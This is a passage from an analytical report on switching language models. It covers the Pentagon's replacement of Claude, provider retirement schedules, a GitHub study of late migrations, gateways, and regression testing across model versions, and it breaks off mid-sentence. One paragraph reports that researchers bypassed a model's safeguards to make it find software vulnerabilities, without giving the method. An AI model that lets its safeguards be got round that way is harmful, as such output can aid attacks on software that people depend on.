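Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said several models were on their way, but it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the department raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.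 In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

A sound substitute for Claude had to remove the Pentagon's reason for distrust, which was the contract. Whether OpenAI's agreement did so is less clear than the announcements suggest. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend its agreement. Scientific American describes the amendment as adding the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had wanted, after heavy criticism of OpenAI from its own staff and the public. If that is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI some of what it had rejected from Anthropic, though the exact wording and who interprets it could make a large difference.

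### Minutes to install, months to rebuild

Connecting another model was apparently the easy part of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," and the magazine itself wrote that a swap on a classified network takes minutes. A good interface should make this possible, and there is no reason to doubt the claim for the narrow task of sending requests to a different model.

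But people had built a lot around Claude. In March, Air Force Times published a Reuters report based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous. Two of the people interviewed said that Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Its Maven-related contracts had a potential value of more than $1 billion, so it had the money and a strong reason to do the work.

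Developers elsewhere in the department were frustrated because they would lose the agents they had made to search through large amounts of data. Such an agent consists of instructions, tools and a sequence of steps, all adjusted to how one model behaves. In principle the developers could keep the text of the instructions, but moving prompts to another model requires its own methods and tests. The department would have needed an interface that covered the agents as well as the requests they send.

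An official said that, for a while, staff used tools like Microsoft Excel to do some tasks by hand that they had previously given to Claude, such as querying large datasets. Spreadsheets were a poor substitute, but they were useful in an emergency because they were already approved and everybody knew how to use them.

Others delayed the replacement. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" it while they kept building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. This may have been a practical judgment rather than stubbornness, since changing suppliers is worth the effort only if the change lasts long enough, and someone who expects Claude back within months will doubt that it can. The delay still added to the eventual work, because every workflow they built with Claude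 in March was another one to rebuild in the summer.

### Approval in less time than predicted

Requalification was expected to be slow. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, who had helped the military introduce AI chatbots, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor predicted it would take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

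The department moved faster than Saunders expected. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the move was complete for the classified systems. He said that Maven and Palantir's other work had changed over "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So most of the work took about six months, although the department missed its original 180-day deadline by at least a little.

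There are three possible explanations. Saunders may have been thinking of a whole new system, whereas Maven stayed in place with one component replaced, so much of its earlier approval may still have been valid. OpenAI and Google are also large companies with experience of government security rules. Finally, Hegseth's January memorandum had created a board to waive approval requirements, and he had told the department to act as if it were at war. The first two explanations would be a success for modular design, but the third would mean that the department saved time by checking less.

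The department has not published test results that would distinguish them. Kane and Chaudhry are worried about the third. They point out that the department went from one approved supplier to eight without a matching increase in staff, legal capacity or equipment for evaluation, and that a presidential directive on AI in June called for reliable systems without naming an office to check them or funding the checks. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations under the AI strategy. This is evidence that the system is overloaded, but it does not show that anyone approved a particular model too early.

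In the Navy's sonar programme, by contrast, testing fell years behind the upgrades. A buyer of AI models can't wait that long, because the model will be obsolete by the time the test report appears. But Maven helps people decide where to drop bombs, so there is a very strong case for thoroughly comparing the old and new models on the same recorded tasks.

### Users' habits

The five conditions mostly concern software and paperwork, but users also have to be ready for the new component. They learn by trial and error which prompts go wrong and which answers need checking. Nobody writes most of this down, and most of it is useless for the next model. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, expected a somewhat higher risk of it early in the transition because users would be looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

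The most skilled users probably had the most to lose, since they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew best where Claude failed. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

The switching cost should include the time people spend changing habits of this kind. If 100,000 people each needed ten hours to get used to a new model, and an hour of their time cost $60, the total would be $60 million, or 30% of the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the department. The true figures are unknown, and the example shows only that this cost, which appears in no contract, can be of the same order as the contract's value.

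It is also hard to tell whether the replacements were better or worse for users. In March a contractor called Claude the best available model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. These remarks are opinions rather than measurements. The contractor was complaining about an unpopular order, and Michael was defending a decision he had played a leading part in. The models had also changed in the six months between the two remarks.

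Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, which is not part of the classified networks and had only ever offered other companies' models, so the comparison does not show how well Claude's replacements performed. The complaint was mainly that GenAI.mil gave users no way to build agents, call the models from their own programs, or use them inside their email, and these limits would have applied to any model in the portal.

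### How complete the replacement is

Michael did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. It could be the share of systems, requests or users, and these may differ a lot. The remaining 10% may also have been the hardest, since people usually move the simple cases first. But Maven, one of the largest and most complicated cases, was apparently finished early. Part of the military had stopped using Claude in Maven almost at once. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a Marine Corps colonel who said on 20 March that the corps would not use it there.

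Toh and Mullins still had doubts on 26 October, writing that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement and that it was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports they link to for the second claim date from March, so they do not contradict what Michael said in September. Their doubt about the replacement is harder to dismiss, because the department has reported how much of the work has moved but has not published a comparison of how well the new models do it.

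*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation under the first law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a national security system. The department could forbid this separately. Code that Claude had already written could therefore stay after Claude was removed. This matters little if the objection is to Anthropic's terms, but it would matter a great deal if somebody suspected the model of sabotage.

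The government was not entirely united about the ban either. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September after remarks by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September decision, or a later administration settles the dispute, the department may want to bring Claude back. In March, some contractors were already considering removing Claude in a way that would allow a quick return. A system that allows this is more modular than one in which ChatGPT has simply replaced Claude.

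### What several suppliers bought

Michael said that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, because the leading company changes every month or so and the one it had chosen might have fallen behind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that a directive Trump signed in June orders national security agencies to take advanced models from several suppliers, and it attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to the previous administration's policy. On 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) cites an official who said the department was building an architecture to prevent lock-in.

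The department has benefited from this. If another supplier refuses its terms, raises its prices or goes out of business, the department can turn to approved alternatives on the same network without starting with security clearances, which took 18 months of vetting for Anthropic. Users can also choose a fast model for one task and a careful one for another. A supplier that knows the department can leave has less power in negotiations, as the economics of switching costs would predict.

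However, approving a supplier does not make its model ready to replace the one in use. If Maven's prompts and workflows now fit ChatGPT, Palantir may have to rebuild them again to use Gemini. To find out how much rebuilding remains, the department would have to run a share of its real work on a second model and keep those results up to date, much as the Air Force would have to keep paying a second maker of AI pilots.

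Using several suppliers also requires more testing. If only four of the eight released a new model every three months, the department would have 16 models a year to evaluate, compared with four from a single supplier. A new model would arrive about every three weeks, and the department's strategy allows 30 days for each. Unless the department expands its testing, new models will become available faster than it can evaluate them.

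The new arrangement does little about control over the model's behaviour. The June directive requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, but this covers changes made after delivery. The government had also told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral judgements, and any of the eight suppliers could do the same. Having more suppliers makes it easier to replace one caught doing this, but does not make such alterations easier to detect.

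The department still depends on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded Maven's development, while Palantir owns the platform that holds the data and connects the models to it. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to run such systems, starting with the data. The department can now change the language model inside Maven, and has done so within months. Replacing Maven itself would be a much larger job, and the eight new agreements do not provide a substitute.

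## What happened when providers retired or withdrew models

The Pentagon gave up Claude over a dispute about contract terms, but most organisations lose a language model because the company that runs it shuts it down to make room for newer ones. This happens several times a year, and each shutdown forces many applications to change models at about the same time. These replacements are easier than most because the provider announces the date and usually recommends a successor, so the customer doesn't have to discover a fault or search for a substitute from scratch.

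### How a hosted model disappears

The complaints office has no copy of its model. Each request it sends includes the model's exact name (for example, claude-3-haiku-20240307), which the provider's computers reject after the shutdown date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the program then receives a 404 error, the code web servers use for a missing page. A company with an outdated software library can keep running its old copy, but the office can only switch to a different model.

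Changing the model name in a program is sometimes not enough. Newer Claude models reject requests that set the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to anything but the default. A program that switches to the new name but keeps a non-default temperature gets a different error.

Providers promise different amounts of notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but preview versions may get only about two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods for "safety or compliance concerns". OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, without saying why. Google Cloud gives some retirement dates only as "not before" a certain day.

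The replacement model may also be retired soon. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 to customers who lost an early version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. Those who chose GPT-5 have to move again by 11 December 2026, and those who chose GPT-4.1 by 14 January 2027. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their company, the customer-service software firm Verint, has to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months in every product built on it.

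Providers also retire the tools around their models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its model-testing service, its agent builder and a feature that stored customers' prompts. An office that relied on these would have to rebuild its tests just when it needed them to choose a new model. Fine-tuned models also stop working when the provider retires their base model. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will not be able to train new ones on OpenAI's self-service platform.

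### What a gateway does

A gateway is software that passes an application's requests to any of several models through one interface. Some companies run one on their own machines, and others pay for one as a service. With a typical gateway, a request from the office would go through five steps:

1. The office's program sends the letter and the instruction in the gateway's format. In place of a model's name it uses a label such as "letter-summary".
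2. The gateway looks up the label in its settings and finds a list of models, with the preferred one first.
3. It translates the request for that model's provider. One provider may expect the standing instruction in a separate field, and another as the first message in the conversation.
4. It sends the request with the right key and translates the answer back into the common format.
5. If the provider returns an error, the gateway tries the next model on the list, which is called the fallback.

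The gateway makes it much easier to connect a substitute. When a provider retires the preferred model, the office can switch by changing one line in the settings, without changing its own program. However, the office also has to trust the gateway, since it holds the keys to every provider.

But the fallback responds to failed requests, so it would not detect a summary that leaves out a deadline. A gateway would keep sending letters to an unreliable model for years as long as the model kept replying. The office may also not notice for months that its first-choice model has been retired, because the gateway switches to the second and the summaries keep arriving.

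### How Kim counted migrations

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, September 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when providers shut down a model or service. It studies open-source applications whose developers store their code on GitHub, which records each change, or commit, with its date and a short message from the developer. Kim searched the messages from 2024 to September 2026 for 22 combinations of words, each pairing the name of a retired model or service with a term such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

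Kim then listed 46 retirements from the official pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched commits to them. A commit counted only if its message named the retired model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim excluded commits that switched to a model that was itself about to retire, such as those from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

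Two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently checked 300 of the matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions and judged that only 62% of the commits were real migrations. Most of the others updated documentation or lists of models, or only mentioned the model's name. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw figures overstated how often developers migrated on time.

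Kim corrected this by reweighting. Of every 100 matched commits, 72 came after the shutdown and 28 before it. If 75% of the later commits and 43% of the earlier ones were real migrations, there would be 54 later migrations and 12 earlier ones, so 82% of real migrations would have come after the shutdown. These two rates are illustrative, since Kim used a separate rate for each provider and period, but the study's main result is also 82% (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%).

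### Mostly late, and mostly to the same provider

The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late changes was 73% both the first time and afterwards, though the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown. With so few projects, Kim could rule out a large improvement but not a smaller one.

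The evidence doesn't fully support Kim's summary that the 82% changed models after their applications had started failing. The two researchers classed only 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs after a shutdown. The true share of broken applications could be higher, because developers don't always mention a failure, but some of the late projects may have had no users to notice one.

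When applications broke, the failure was usually obvious, but in 8% of the real migrations it was silent. The program caught the error and continued with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Code like this hides the provider's error, which is the clearest sign that a model needs replacing.

In 94% of the migrations, developers edited source code, not just settings or documentation. Kim infers that they had written the model's name directly into the program. About a quarter had to edit three or more files. The size of the change depended on what the application did.

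| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Retrieval applications search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages. Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the extra training does not carry over to another model. The figures for the three larger types are less certain. Among migrations that the researchers had checked by hand, the medians for these types ranged from 224 to 411 lines, while the median for prompt-only applications was still seven.

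Six lines is very little, but the count leaves out the work of testing. Only 4.5% of the matched messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and only 11% of the changes added a line that checked a result. So the typical developer switched to the successor and skipped most of the requalification. This may be acceptable for a hobby project, but in the complaints office it would mean that nobody had checked whether the new model finds the deadlines.

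Changing provider was rare. Of the 2,236 commits that named a destination, about 8% moved to another company, and a further 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Customers of many providers could presumably have switched by changing a few lines of code, so the effort of connecting a rival's model can't fully explain why they stayed. The provider's own successor model was probably the safest guess for someone in a hurry, and a retirement gives little reason to distrust the company.

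### How much longer notice helps

Migrations away from Anthropic's models were late 89% of the time, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic also gave the shortest notice, between 60 and 114 days for the models in the study. By contrast, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, and only 13% of migrations away from it were late.

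Kim estimated that the odds of a late migration fall by about three quarters each time the notice becomes 2.7 times as long. At that rate, doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%. If 89% of customers are late with 60 days' notice (odds of about 8 to 1), 76% would still be late with 120 days (about 3 to 1).

Longer notice plausibly reduces late migrations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone affected by a given retirement gets the same notice, so the thousands of commits provide only 13 separate cases to compare. Across those cases, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Assistants API was the only case with a firm notice of a year, and developers may have planned ahead because leaving it meant rewriting part of their application. OpenAI gave six months' notice for one of its GPT-4 preview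 models, and 97% of those migrations were still late.

A long but vague deadline seems to have little effect. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers left the model at a steady rate of roughly 25 a week before and after both dates. By contrast, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, apparently prompted by the model's disappearance.

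### Why gateways did not make developers punctual

Only about 3% of the migrations were in applications that already used a gateway or something similar, a modular design that is supposed to make models easy to replace. Of these migrations, 70% came after the shutdown, almost the same as the 72% in applications without one.

This makes sense because a gateway reduces the work of changing models, but somebody still has to read the announcement, find out which applications use the model, choose a successor and take responsibility for the change. A gateway may even weaken the incentive to start early, since a developer who expects the job to take five minutes can reasonably leave it until the last day and then forget. Providers email their warnings to the account holder, who may be a contractor who left long ago. Kim found that several developers learned of the retirement from the error itself.

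The 70% is uncertain, however. It comes from 115 commits, so chance alone could move it by about eight percentage points either way. Kim's keyword rule also missed more than half of the gateways that the two researchers recognised, and among the migrations they checked, the share with an existing gateway was 7%. More importantly, the developers who benefit most from a gateway may be missing. If the model's name is in a settings page outside the code, changing it creates no commit, so the sample leaves out such changes and includes only gateway users who still had to edit files.

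A late commit is also weaker evidence of an outage if the application had a working fallback. The gateway could have moved traffic to the second model within seconds of the shutdown, even if the developer removed the retired model's name a month later. The result is therefore good evidence that gateways do not prompt developers to update their code, but it is little help in estimating how many outages gateways prevent.

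The study does not clearly show that gateways reduce the work. Kim concludes that they make the fix smaller, but applications with an existing gateway needed a median of 20 added lines, while those without any gateway needed eight. The most likely explanation is that developers install gateways in larger applications, which have more to change. A fair comparison would need applications of similar size. Installing a gateway during the migration, as about 4% did, took 164 lines.

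Someone has to add reminders separately. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates that software can read, so the office's program could check them every night and alert two named people 90 days ahead. Anthropic lets customers export a list of the models they use. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway, has added a tool that finds keys still using a retiring model and notifies their owners before the deadline. LiteLLM also offers model names ending in "-latest" that keep working as newer versions arrive. These names avoid the shutdown error, but they can switch the application to a new model that nobody has tested for it.

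All of this depends on the provider announcing a retirement date. Nobody announces when a model has become unreliable or an attacker has tampered with it, so an operator who misses published retirement dates will probably handle those problems even less well.

### What the study could not see

Kim's search missed developers who changed models without mentioning the old one in their message, and those whose applications stayed broken, so the share that failed to act in time may be higher than 82%. It may also be lower, because Kim counted developers as late if they stopped using a model before the shutdown but deleted its name afterwards. GitHub also limits search results, which may have left out some of the busiest months.

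The biggest gap in the evidence is private software. Many open-source projects are experiments with no paying customers, and a company with thousands of users has much more reason to prepare. Verint, for example, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Kim found that 86% of open-source migrations from that model were late, whereas Casey and colleagues compared possible replacements for Verint as the shutdown approached. Company vetting for privacy, licences and cost had already excluded many models, and two more failed because they could not reliably keep to the required answer format.

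Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's recommended successor, gave the most correct answers. But it cost more and was not available in all the regions, so Verint chose two other companies' models, one as the main replacement and one for customers who needed file processing. The replacement was well run, but this is the company's own account of one product, and companies rarely publish papers about model shutdowns they overlooked.

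### Two Claude models withdrawn in one evening

A government can override a provider's promised notice period. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a US export-control order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they sent requests.

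The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Many customers switched to Opus 4.8, so if the danger behind the order was real, their substitute posed a similar one.

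The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and global access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* calls the suspension the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model, and notes that the immediate damage was limited because the model had been in use for only three days.

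Gateways could not keep Claude Fable 5 available. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told users that the company did not know if or when access would return. Requests for the model failed on the gateway of Netlify, a web-hosting company, according to a copy of its incident notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The notice lists the incident as resolved on 15 June, although the model did not return until July.

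Whether a request failed depended on how the customer had set up the application. At LLM Gateway, which also suspended Fable 5, requests that named the model returned an error, while automatic routing chose another model. Users of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lost Fable 5 too, but GitHub (2026) kept the other Claude models available.

The most detailed account of coping with a withdrawal comes from Cosmic, a content-management service with a product to sell. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Spiro (2026) writes that Cosmic automatically moved all its customers' Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8, with no downtime and no changes to their code. This is credible, since Opus 4.8 came from the same provider and was still running. But Cosmic's rule was to choose the best remaining model from the same provider, which would not have helped the Pentagon in February. Spiro also doesn't say whether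 the agents worked as well on Opus 4.8. They stayed on it after 1 July unless the customer switched them back.

There is little other evidence. In the post *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a developer describes a similar move to Opus 4.8, but claims six days of work with a model that had been out for three. Fortune (2026) reported that the episode unsettled European businesses, many of which depend on American models. None of these accounts measures how many applications stopped, for how long, or how much worse the substitute was. The episode therefore shows that a prepared customer could keep running when one very new model disappeared. It is much weaker evidence about losing a model that a company has used for a year and built its prompts around.

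Gartner advised customers to approve a substitute for each kind of work instead of accepting the provider's automatic fallback for everything, and to pause work where lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. The office might let another model summarise routine letters, for example, while staff read anything about an eviction themselves. It would have to decide this in advance, because there was no time to compare models on 12 June.

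Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's own products passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers that the model itself was the same and advised them to set up fallbacks for blocked requests. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and switched back on 1 July could therefore get different results under the same model name.

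## Getting the same behaviour from a different model

A new model can accept every request the old one did and still break the system, because its answers may differ in ways the rest of the system can't handle.

In 2015, Sculley and other Google engineers summed up the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* with the rule "changing anything changes everything". Their example was a model that combines many input signals. If one signal changes, retraining may alter the weight of all the others, so engineers cannot improve one part in isolation. The paper concerns models that companies trained themselves. The complaints office doesn't train its model, but it has fitted its prompts, programs and working habits to that model.

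### What depends on the old model

The most obvious example is the prompt, which *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a behavioural specification that a different model may interpret differently. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on short programming tasks. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, solved 92.3% of them with a prompt written for GPT-4o and 98.4% with one optimised for o3. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models and reports that prompts optimised for one mostly made no difference to the others' accuracy or reduced it, with an average drop of 1.4%.

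Trimming a prompt to save money may make it harder to get the same behaviour from a different model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened the examples in a prompt as far as they could while keeping it working for each model. The prompt shortened for one mid-sized Qwen model failed on all five other models. A larger Qwen model worked with most of the prompts shortened for other models.

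Software that uses a model's answers also depends on their format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes small manual tests in which some Claude models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. Such differences might stop a program, even though a person could work around most of them.

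Refusals can be harder to notice. In the same tests, three newer Claude models returned an empty record because of security concerns, while the older Claude 3.5 Haiku filled it in. Suppose the office's new model does this with a letter that quotes a threat. The empty list of deadlines has the right format, so the software treats the letter as having no deadlines.

Thresholds set on the old model's scores can also stop working when the model is replaced. If the office asks for an urgency score from 0 to 100 and opens every letter above 70 first, a new model that scores everything ten points lower will put some urgent letters below the threshold, even if it ranks them perfectly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports a similar shift in models that grade how well a document answers a search query. With one detailed set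 of grading questions, a third of the regressions in Google's Gemini Flash series came from newer versions that gave zero to slightly relevant documents.

Agents add more dependencies. Wang and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 uses a special message role for tool calls that GPT models don't have, so instructions for using a tool may need rewriting. Changing the model can also affect how often an agent keeps to its rules under pressure. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that this rate shifted by 2.5 or 3.3 percentage points in two of three pairs of models.

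Few developers seem to adjust for any of this. Only 8% of the changes that Kim matched to a model's retirement modified a prompt.

### How a higher score can hide worse answers

Suppose the office tests two models on 1,000 letters. The old one handles 900 correctly. The new one correctly handles 80 of the 100 letters the old one got wrong, but mishandles 60 that the old one got right, so it scores 920.

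| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the 60 cases negative flips and divides them by the total number of cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%. The average doesn't show these flips because it depends only on the difference between fixes and breaks, 80 − 60 = 20. A model would also score 920 if it fixed 20 letters and broke none, or if it fixed all 100 and broke 80.

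The staff would notice the difference, because 60 of the new model's 80 failures are on letters that the old model got right. If a regression does more than 80/60, or about 1.33, times as much harm as a fix prevents, the office is worse off with the higher-scoring model. That could easily happen if the staff already double-check the kinds of letter that the old model got wrong.

A case-by-case test finds the 60 letters in four steps:

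1. The office runs both models on the same letters.
2. It marks every answer against a reference answer.
3. It sorts the letters into the four inner cells of the table.
4. Somebody reads the letters in the "old right, new wrong" cell and looks for what they have in common.

If 40 of the 60 are eviction notices, the office can revise the prompt or let staff read those letters themselves. If the 60 have nothing in common, they will be much harder to protect against.

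There seems to be no reliable way to predict regressions without testing for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined clues such as the new model's confidence in its answer, and found that the best clue depended on the task and the update.

### How often this happens

The best measurements come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. In July and August 2026 they gave 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each question 50 times per model, changing only the model's name in the request. A question counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

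| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
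| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

So the office's 6% is realistic for a hard test. It may be too high for routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. On several popular tests, the models nearly always gave the same result, so few questions could have revealed a change.

The repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the success rate on a letter falls from 95% with the old model to 50% with the new one, running each model once gives a right answer from the old and a wrong one from the new only 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of the time. Xu and Wu checked this by picking one run at random for each question and model. Across all nine comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the single runs showed 87 of the 202 reliable regressions, along with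 88 other changes from right to wrong that were not reliable regressions.

Larger jumps between models can reduce performance much more. Yu and colleagues kept a simple grading prompt fixed while replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, and exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% to 36% on one set of documents and from 60% to 39% on another. They report a regression rate of 28%, which must be a share of all cases. They describe it as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but the scores fell too far for that. With the more detailed grading questions, the same replacement improved agreement slightly, so whether a new model does better or worse can depend on the prompt.

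### Tursio's prompt migration

Tursio's software lets people search company databases by asking questions in ordinary English. Each question triggers an average of 33 calls to language models, so if each call failed once in 1,000 times, about 3% of questions would involve an error.

Tursio wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI later retired. The prompts had passed every regression test with that model. Without any changes, they passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, *Prompt Migration*, 2025).

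Both new models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.1 did not sort results for questions about the "last three months", because the prompt did not explicitly tell it to. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's program could not interpret.

Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format, what to return when there were no filters, and when to infer a column the user had not named. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

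OpenAI gave Tursio only three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4.5-preview, to which the company had already moved. Tursio therefore prepared for later changes by collecting 110 test questions from hundreds of customers' workloads. The easy questions used basic database operations such as filtering, grouping and sorting, the moderate ones were rewordings or earlier failures, and the hard ones left an operation unstated. The company now migrates in five steps:

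1. It runs the 110 questions on the new model.
2. It revises the prompts for the tasks that failed.
3. It uses the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. It repeats the test until every question passes.
5. It runs the older regression tests, and if any fail, it adds new questions and starts again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the new procedure takes a couple of weeks. This is good evidence that tests save time, but it is one company's account. The team had also gained experience, and its more explicit prompts may have been easier to move. Developers revised the prompts until the tests passed, which makes the perfect score less impressive, and questions outside the tests could still fail. Tripathi and colleagues admit that they had too few test questions that combine several database tables.

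### Verint's end-of-life framework

Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku, in the customer-service system described earlier, followed a more statistical procedure. The system answers questions from a set of source documents and should return "I don't know" when they don't contain the answer. Casey and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Select models that have passed the company's vetting and cost limits.
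2. Drop any that cannot keep to the required output format.
3. Count the "I don't know" answers and estimate how often each model is correct, compared with the old one.
4. Drop models that are slower, refuse much more often or are not measurably as good.
5. Check the style of the answers, and revise the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose one or more models that cover every region and function.

The third step is difficult because people are too slow to mark thousands of answers, and automatic markers make mistakes. Casey and colleagues therefore tested the automatic markers first, comparing each one's verdicts on a sample of answers with those that three people had reached together. On Verint's own test questions, a marker from a standard toolkit accepted an estimated 76% of the correct answers but also 69% of the wrong ones, so it was almost useless. The team's best marker, a language model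 that could see the full source documents, accepted 37 of 40 correct answers and five of 14 wrong ones.

After a small adjustment for the size of the sample, that gives acceptance rates of 90.5% for correct answers and 37.5% for wrong ones. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

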